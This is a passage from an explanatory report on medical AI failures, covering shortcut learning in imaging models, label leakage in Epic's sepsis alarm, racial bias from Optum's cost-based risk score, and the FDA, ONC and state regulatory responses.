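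*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024) demonstrated the problem with a deliberately absurd task. Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Because a knee X-ray is so unlikely to show what someone drinks, readers look for another explanation, such as differences between clinics and their patients. The beer score is close to the 0.750 that the NIH pneumonia model achieved in its internal test, and a similar score on a plausible medical task might not prompt anyone to look further.

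### Effects on products

No manufacturer appears to have changed or withdrawn a cleared product because of these findings. Zech and colleagues studied models they had trained themselves, which no hospital had bought. The COVID-19 audit concerned a field in which few systems were close to clinical use. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, a 2021 analysis of 463 papers, classed only 12 as mature. The findings gave buyers a reason to question similar products, but did not show that any particular product had the fault.

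In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell AI software that counts as a medical device. Its public list of authorised AI devices had 343 entries when it first appeared, according to Citeline's *New FDA Web Page Spotlights AI/ML Progress*. In July 2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247. Of those, 253 were authorised in 2024, compared with 10 in the first decade of authorisations, which began in 1995. By September 2026 the total had reached 1,614, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Radiology, where researchers had documented these shortcuts, accounts for 76% of the entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

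These figures show no sign that trust collapsed among manufacturers or at the FDA. They are much weaker evidence about hospitals, because a device can be on the list without anyone using it. In 2023, when the FDA had cleared more than 520 algorithms, Banerjee and colleagues observed that hospitals were still slow to adopt them, but did not attribute the delay to shortcuts. The totals also cannot show how many devices the FDA would have authorised if nobody had published these findings.

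The growth also doesn't mean that the FDA ignored the problem. About 96% of the devices on the 2025 list went through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA staff review each application, and a product that had learned to recognise hospitals might pass or fail depending on which tests they required.

New products still use designs in which researchers have found shortcuts. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, September 2026) reported that the FDA had cleared software, built on a foundation model, that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Kauffmann and colleagues had found that one medical foundation model matched chest X-rays by their printed annotations. Their finding is a reason to test DeepHealth's product for the same fault, but it is not evidence that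 the product has it.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA warned about this kind of failure in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance issued on January 7, 2025. It said that a model can learn features specific to a scanner, a group of patients or a clinical site that have little to do with anatomy or disease. This can happen, for example, if the same machine took all the images of diseased patients, or if photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer, include a ruler. The FDA added that such errors are particularly hard to find when the same misleading feature appears in both the training and the validation data.

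The FDA's main recommendation is that test data should generally come from sites that were not involved in developing the model. Results from a single site are usually not enough, and the FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also asks manufacturers to describe the equipment they used and the conditions under which they collected their data, and to report results separately for relevant groups of patients.

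Under this approach, the developer of a pneumonia detector trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data could not rely on its internal AUROC of 0.931. A test in Indiana would have produced an AUROC of only 0.815. Testing at separate sites would be less useful against the chest tube shortcut, since the tubes appear wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs. Reporting results separately for patients with and without tubes would reveal the shortcut, but the manufacturer would first have to suspect the tubes. Explaining one model's failure can therefore help testers of other models decide which groups to compare.

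The guidance closely matches the findings of Zech and DeGrave, but this doesn't show that it resulted from them. Where the FDA describes features specific to scanners and sites, it supports its point about AI bias with a 2019 article in *MIT Technology Review*, not either X-ray study. Where it warns against overlap between training and validation data, it cites statistical papers, one from 2000. The agency attributes its recommendations in general to its experience reviewing devices and to current regulatory research. That research may have included the X-ray studies, but the case for separate test data predates both.

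The influence on researchers is easier to trace. Banerjee and colleagues cite Zech's experiments when they discuss combining data from several institutions to train and test a model, which they call the most widely adopted remedy in medical imaging. They also cite the finding that training data with equal disease rates across sites gave better results, and balancing the rates in this way addresses the identified cause of the failure.

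The FDA's recommendations are not binding, and the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. For fiscal 2026, the FDA had put the final version on its B-list, the second tier of priorities. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027 and aims to finish it within 12 months.

### A request to skip review

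The FDA's decision on a petition from Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, is firmer evidence of how far the agency trusts such products. The petition asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. It would have let manufacturers decide how to monitor and control a device's risks after it went on sale. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and refused the request on April 1, 2026.

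The FDA argued that a company's success with one device does not show that it can develop the next one properly. Over several years, it had put every application for one category of diagnostic software on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of those applicants already had authorisation for a similar product. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale among the agency's concerns.

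These reasons apply whatever causes a model to fail, so the refusal is not evidence that the shortcut findings changed the FDA's mind. It does show that the agency kept requiring evidence for individual products while authorising hundreds of them. If the tests can detect the faults, that approach is closer to calibrated trust than a general ban or a general exemption would be.

Harrison.ai's petition had also argued that radiologists would readily notice changes in a device's performance by looking at the images. The FDA disagreed. In breast cancer screening, for example, a doctor often can't tell without a biopsy whether the software's alarm is true or false. Knowing about hospital markers would not solve this problem, because a radiologist can see the metal token on an X-ray and still not know whether it affected the model's answer. A later trial tested how well clinicians cope with this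 by giving them deliberately biased AI advice.

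## A sepsis alarm that relied on doctors' own orders

Unlike the pneumonia detectors that Zech and colleagues studied, the Epic Sepsis Model was already running in hundreds of American hospitals when researchers reported that it relied partly on doctors' own decisions. At the time, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used electronic health records software from the model's maker, Epic Systems, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

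Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection that causes the patient's organs to begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in hospital has it. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but the first symptoms are vague, so an alarm that went off before doctors suspected sepsis would be valuable.

Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. It used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 or 20 minutes. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital used 6.

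### How a doctor's decision gets into the score

The first version used logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total, s, into a risk of 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Antibiotics were among the inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's total is −3.5, a risk of about 3%, and that an antibiotic order adds 1. The risk rises to about 8%, although the patient's pulse, temperature and blood results have not changed. If the alarm threshold is 6%, the doctor gets a sepsis warning because they just ordered a drug for a suspected infection.

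Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers who tested the model, said that Epic had trained it on sepsis cases identified from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it could not learn from cases they missed.

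Researchers call this problem label leakage because information about the answer gets into the inputs. It can give even a trivial program a high score. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. A program that only checks for an antibiotic order has an AUROC of 0.85. If it has to predict before doctors place the orders, it gives every patient the same score and its AUROC is 0.5.

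An antibiotic order differs from the source tag on the horse photographs because it is a real sign of infection. A researcher counting sepsis cases in old records could reasonably use such orders. The order becomes a shortcut when the task is to warn doctors early, since the doctor who placed it already suspects an infection. The alarm could also mislead that doctor, who might take it for an independent second opinion when it is partly based on their own order.

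### The 2021 test at Michigan

In 2021, Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of the hospitalisations. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported.

At Michigan's threshold, the model flagged 33% of the sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 17% of the other hospitalisations. In 1,000 typical hospitalisations, about 66 would involve sepsis. The model would flag 22 of them, miss 44, and raise about 159 false alarms. Only 12% of the flagged patients would have sepsis, so clinicians would need to evaluate eight to find one case.

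Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the university's account, Singh said that Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. He did not accuse the company of miscalculating. On this view, both figures could be correct, but only the lower one showed how useful the alarm would be to a hospital.

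Other tests produced lower figures than Epic's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of the sepsis model and got an AUROC of 0.65. Two came from Michigan, and the third covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Leakage was therefore only one of several possible reasons for the poor results.

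### Predictions made before treatment began

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the leakage explanation by changing which predictions counted. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they took the model's highest score before a cut-off time. They moved the cut-off from the patient's discharge to when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and finally to the first sign that doctors suspected it. That sign could be an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test used to assess sepsis).

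| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing in the period when a warning would have been most useful. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

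The AUROC of 0.87 came from a hospital that had not supplied any of Epic's training data, so testing at a new site would not have exposed the leakage if the testers had counted every prediction. Antibiotic orders, like the chest tubes in X-rays, appear in every hospital's data.

Part of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 occurred because the record gives any model less information early in a hospital stay. In the sepsis cases, it held a median of 22 clinical orders when doctors first acted and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of Epic's drop might have occurred without any leakage.

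The researchers also examined each kind of order separately. Performance fell most, to 0.53, when they counted only predictions made before a blood culture. It barely fell, to 0.61, when they counted only those made before intravenous fluids. This pattern fits the leakage explanation, because doctors often order a blood culture when they strongly suspect sepsis. It also suggests that doctors' suspicions reached the model through other orders as well as antibiotics.

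This evidence is weaker than that from the edited horse photographs, because Kamran and colleagues inferred the cause from timing rather than deleting the antibiotic input and running Epic's model again. In the university's suitably cautious announcement, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said the team suspected that some of the data encoded clinicians' suspicions, perhaps unintentionally.

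### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in November 2022, more than a year before the 2024 study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the redesign. But much of the explanation was already public. Singh had criticised the definition of onset in 2021. That September, the health news outlet STAT published a report, later cited by Kamran and colleagues, suggesting that the model performed poorly because of the choice of input variables.

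Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list three faults that may have held back the first version: it used antibiotics as predictors, its definition of sepsis was not a clinical one, and it did not transfer well between hospitals. Epic changed the design to address all three:

- The new version relies less on antibiotic orders.
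- It learns from a standard clinical definition, Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure.
- Each health system can train it on its own patients.

Epic also replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

These repairs closely match the published diagnosis, which suggests that the criticism influenced the redesign, although Epic's engineers could have found the same faults independently.

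Andrew Wong, who had led the 2021 study, also led a test of the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each system had trained the model on its own patients and was using it to alert staff. The researchers counted only predictions made before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They then repeated the analysis, also excluding predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. To compare false alarms, they set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

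| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before doctors' first order | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 when the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had acted, so the second version seems to depend much less on doctors' decisions. Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were also close to the independent results this time.

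The redesign accounts for only part of the rise from 0.63. Wong and colleagues ran the first version silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Their study included many people who visited the emergency department briefly, and a model can often easily tell them apart from seriously ill inpatients. The fairest comparison is between the two versions on the same patients, and the second did better at all four sites.

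False alarms remained common. At the 60% setting, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged by the second version did not have sepsis, compared with 86% to 93% for the first. The burden looks heavier when hospitals count individual alerts, because staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that developed within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more accurate.

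The results also leave out some of the patients who most needed a warning. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour for patients who did not yet have a blood count. This removed patients who developed sepsis during that hour, 10% of the sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan.

Doctors' judgement also remains part of the definition of sepsis. Under the version of Sepsis-3 used in the study, a patient has a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics, so untreated cases don't count. An alert could even help bring about the diagnosis it predicts by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

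Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that effect by hiding the scores from clinicians. They tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, before deciding whether to use it. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition. The AUROC did not fall when they excluded predictions made after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded those made after the first lactate order. The model may therefore still depend partly on doctors' suspicions, although earlier predictions are also harder to make.

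In Dutta and colleagues' results, the AUROC also depended heavily on the mix of patients. About two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. A hospital that plans to use the alarm on its wards should expect an AUROC closer to 0.75 than to 0.89.

### Hospitals that changed versions and hospitals that stayed

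By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic figures reported by Wong and colleagues. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, nearly three years after its replacement appeared. Three months earlier, Epic had counted 78 organisations on the second version and 125 on the first, so customers seem to have been switching gradually.

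These figures show no general collapse of trust in Epic or in sepsis alarms. Many customers accepted Epic's new model even though the previous one had performed poorly. The counts don't show why, and customers may have been responding to the repair, to Epic's new test results or to a routine software upgrade. The counts also exclude hospitals that switched the alarm off.

It is harder to explain why so many organisations stayed with the first version. Some may not have known how poorly it worked for them. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. To others, it may have seemed good enough. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version, so hospitals' experiences with it must have varied widely.

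Changing versions also takes work. Mass General Brigham had to match each of the model's inputs to its own records and then train the model on about 250,000 encounters. A small hospital may not have enough staff or patients to do this. It would also have to choose a new threshold. In Wong and colleagues' study, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so one hospital could not simply copy another's.

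Caution may have kept other hospitals from switching to the second version. Before February 2026, nobody had published an independent test of it at several health systems. Hospitals that had learned from the first version to distrust Epic's own figures had good reason to wait for such a test, even though they would keep using a model with a known fault in the meantime.

Hospitals do not always stop relying on a system when they learn it has a fault. University of Michigan researchers published the AUROC of 0.63 in 2021 and the timing-based explanation in February 2024, but the university's own hospital kept using the first version for alerts until it changed to the second in November 2024. According to Wong and colleagues, the four health systems could not switch off the alerts to run a silent test because they depended on these models for clinical care. Sepsis guidelines strongly recommend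 screening, so a hospital without a better alarm ready might keep a weak one.

None of these studies measured whether clinicians treated the alerts differently after learning about the leakage. A doctor who understood it could have discounted any alert that followed their own order. But alerts that appeared before any order would still have been unreliable, so understanding the leakage could not have made the first version a useful early warning.

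### A federal rule on model cards

The sepsis model's weaknesses depended on its inputs, how Epic had defined sepsis, and where Epic had tested the model, none of which a buyer could see from the score. A federal rule later required software companies to disclose this kind of information in a model card, a standard document that describes a model's purpose, training data, tests and known limits.

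The rule, known as HTI-1, came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which finalised it in late 2023. ONC sets standards for certifying health records software, a process separate from the FDA's review of medical devices. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC said this part of the rule was meant to make the development and details of predictive algorithms more visible to the people who use them.

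From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, and how well it performed. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

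The rule covered sepsis prediction, which Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives as an example. That is not evidence that the findings about Epic's model led to the rule.

A model card that listed antibiotics as an input and defined onset as the time of a doctor's intervention might have helped a careful buyer of the first version work out that the alarm could come too late. But a card can also give false reassurance. Epic supplied an information sheet, and the Michigan researchers found that the model performed much worse than the sheet indicated. A buyer who looked only at the sheet's AUROC would have trusted the model more after reading it.

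### The rule's repeal and the dispute over its readers

In December 2025, ONC proposed a second rule, HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven others, in one case by dropping the model card requirements. The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed this change in a letter, setting out ONC's reasons and replying to each.

ONC's first reason was that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. It said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute, and no published research showing that the cards had helped health care organisations evaluate AI or use it effectively. Developers of certified software had complained that other technology companies could sell similar tools without the same oversight. ONC expected that removing the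 requirement would reduce the burden on developers of certified software and encourage innovation. It also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

California replied in a letter that hospitals needed the information to choose and oversee their tools. Its attorney general had begun asking hospitals about such software in August 2022. Many said they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and said important details were proprietary. The state argued that ONC should improve the cards if some providers found them hard to use. It also warned that without the cards, providers would find it harder to comply with a federal nondiscrimination rule.

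On this argument, the readers who matter are the hospital staff who approve a tool, since a nurse answering an alert at night has no time to study its training data. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide for hospital teams that govern AI, gives this some support. It tells those teams to require the source attributes before accepting a clinical AI tool, and reports that the rule led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards for tools they had built themselves.

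Neither side had strong evidence about what readers did with the cards. ONC based its claim on a lack of published evidence, but the requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC made its proposal, which gave researchers little time to study it. ONC had also mentioned administrators, so pointing to readers outside the clinic does not fully answer the claim.

California cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated AI transparency as important. But people can value a document they never open, and the respondents belonged to an organisation that promotes this kind of disclosure. The guide is better evidence that hospitals had a use for the cards, though it doesn't identify any hospital that rejected a tool or changed a threshold because of a card. Records of purchasing decisions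 would be more informative than counts of clinicians who opened a card.

California also used the sepsis findings to argue for keeping the disclosure rule, whether or not they had contributed to the rule's creation. A footnote to the state's discussion of biased algorithms cites the 2021 Michigan study and a news report on Epic's redesign.

ONC finalised HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. The final rule was much narrower than the proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It removed 14 criteria instead of 34 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), but it still removed the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The $1.55 billion saving is an estimate for the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost.

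ONC said its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), was generally intended to reduce the burden on developers, give them more time for providers' needs, and increase competition so that providers have more choice. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health records software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards in its statement.

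The rule takes effect on December 27, 2026, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, 2027. Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they negotiate a contract, and the Coalition for Health AI introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems in 2025. A large academic centre can also test a model on its own patients, as Michigan did. A small hospital has less power to demand documents from a vendor and fewer staff to run such a test. If its staff had been reading the cards, it is likely to lose the most from the repeal.

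## Health cost as a stand-in for illness

Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict when doctors would act, because Epic had used doctors' actions to date the onset of the disease. A widely used algorithm from Optum, a health services company owned by UnitedHealth Group, also predicted the wrong thing. Hospitals and insurers used it to find the patients who most needed extra care, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a proxy, a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* that this choice gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

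Health systems use these scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with a primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

At the hospital in the study, the algorithm calculated scores from the previous year's insurance claims. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. The hospital asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

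### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a white patient and a Black patient have the same four chronic illnesses. The white patient lives near a clinic and sees specialists regularly, which costs $2,250 a year per illness, or $9,000 in total. The Black patient has a long journey to the clinic and can't easily take time off work, so this patient misses some of that care. The care they do receive costs $1,500 a year per illness, or $6,000 in total. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives the two patients scores of 9,000 and 6,000. If the programme admits everyone who scores above 8,000, only the white patient gets in.

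The Black patient would need six illnesses to qualify, at which point their care would cost $9,000, the same as for the white patient with four. Checking these predictions against the bills would reveal no error, because care for every patient with a score of 9,000 did cost $9,000. The fault appears only when someone compares the scores with how ill the patients are.

### The gap at equal scores

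Obermeyer and colleagues could make that comparison because they had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the patients' medical records. Researchers seldom get such access to a commercial product. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, who received primary care through one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
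|---|---|---|
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Average yearly cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, but the two groups' costs were nearly the same at any given score. Blood tests and blood pressure readings confirmed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers estimated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in mortality.

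One common test of fairness is whether a score is calibrated across groups, meaning that patients with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their race. A score R is calibrated for an outcome Y if E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]. Optum's algorithm roughly passed this test when Y was cost and failed it when Y was illness. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) had already warned, in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, that a calibrated model can preserve a bias present in the outcome it predicts.

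Average spending did not reveal the problem either, because Black patients in the sample cost more than white patients, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. But they were considerably sicker. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less than white patients. They had fewer hospital operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients. They suggest several possible causes, including the difficulty of reaching a clinic, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Patients with Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

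To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Why the diagnosis pointed to a repair

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, and once the researchers had identified cost as the cause of this gap, the obvious repair was to predict something else. Someone who didn't know the cause might have tried to remove race from the inputs or collect more data about Black patients. Neither would have worked, because the algorithm already left out race and predicted Black patients' costs well. Even a perfect prediction of cost would have left the gap in place.

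They tested this by training three new models on the hospital's data. The models used the same method and also excluded race, but each predicted a different quantity. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
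|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, and the group accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as before. But it accounted for less of the total cost, which matters to an insurer that wants to find its most expensive patients. A health system that mainly wants to prevent emergencies might prefer to predict avoidable cost. Choosing a new target therefore requires deciding what the programme is for.

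The 26.7% is also well below the 46.5% in the simulation, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. The larger figure, which news reports repeated, is better read as a measure of the problem than as a forecast of what a fix would achieve.

Counting illnesses can also mislead, because an illness enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it. Patients who have trouble getting care may therefore look healthier than they are. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) quotes Obermeyer as saying that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, and that the hard part is deciding which variable to use.

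Other researchers have since used the cost example to test tools that help with this decision. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing possible targets before building a full model. Its developers report that data from 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, were enough to identify the least biased of the three targets in the table.

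### Optum's reply

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted Optum only after they had finished their analysis. The company repeated it on its own national data on 3,695,943 commercially insured people and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. The researchers and Optum then used past data to test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers, who were working without pay, hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the product.

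Optum publicly thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". It said that the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to choose patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC, made a similar point in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, saying that the study covered one medical centre's use of the algorithm and that good practice was to combine several kinds of information. She also described the algorithm as a rules-based system rather than AI, although Obermeyer calls it AI. The fault comes from the choice of what to predict, so it would be the same in either case.

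The study's evidence suggests that doctors corrected little of the scores' bias at this hospital, which weakens Optum's defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands. But these patients enrolled before the study appeared, and a doctor who knew that the score measured cost might have looked harder at sick patients with low scores.

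UnitedHealth also welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but that was part of the problem. A hospital that took this as evidence that the tool worked would have been falsely reassured.

A hospital that learns of the fault still has to decide how it would choose patients without the algorithm. Burghard warned that giving up such tools would be "throwing the baby out with the bathwater". Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that people should compare an audited algorithm with human decisions before concluding that it makes things worse. He said his team had found that algorithms in health, criminal justice and education were biased, but less so than people. The team had not published those analyses, and the Optum study did not test how doctors would have chosen patients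 without a score.

### New York's letter and the senators' inquiries

On October 25, 2019, the day after the study came out, New York's Department of Financial Services and Department of Health wrote to David Wichmann, the chief executive of UnitedHealth. They asked the company to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or to stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The departments also wrote that New York law prohibits insurers from relying on a discriminatory algorithm.

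The letter is unusually direct evidence that an explanation of an AI failure influenced a regulator. It cites the *Science* study, as FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reports, and repeats the study's account of the cause. The regulators object that the algorithm relied on "historic spending" and so favoured white patients, who had had better access to care. They could not have made this objection if they had known only that the scores were unequal.

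UnitedHealth could not disprove the bias in the existing version, because Optum had already reproduced it, but UnitedHealth could have offered the repaired version instead. The two departments do not appear to have announced an outcome, so it is unclear whether the letter led Optum to change the product or any insurer to stop using it.

In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services told insurers not to use AI systems or outside data until they had tested them for unfair discrimination. If a test shows a disproportionate effect on a demographic group, the insurer must look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. That step resembles what Obermeyer and Optum did when they changed the target. But the resemblance is weak evidence that the study led to the guidance, which came almost five years after the letter and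 also applies to life, property and casualty insurers.

Two US senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, also wrote to executives at major insurers after the study. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), written testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Obermeyer said he believed their letters "had a great impact", but he did not name any insurer that had changed its practice.

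### California's hospitals and the removal of race

In a letter supporting the federal model card rule, the California Department of Justice (2023) described early findings from its inquiry into racial bias in hospital software. The department called the Obermeyer study "groundbreaking" and used it as its first example of algorithmic discrimination. The study had thus become part of the state's case for regulation, although the letter does not say that the study prompted the inquiry.

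Some hospitals told the state that they had removed race from their data, but none of them reported checking whether this affected bias. The state again cited the Obermeyer study to point out that a tool can be badly inaccurate even without race among its inputs. The study gave these hospitals good reason to distrust the change they had made. Either they had not heard the study's explanation of the bias, or they remembered only that an algorithm was biased.

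### The federal rule on decision tools

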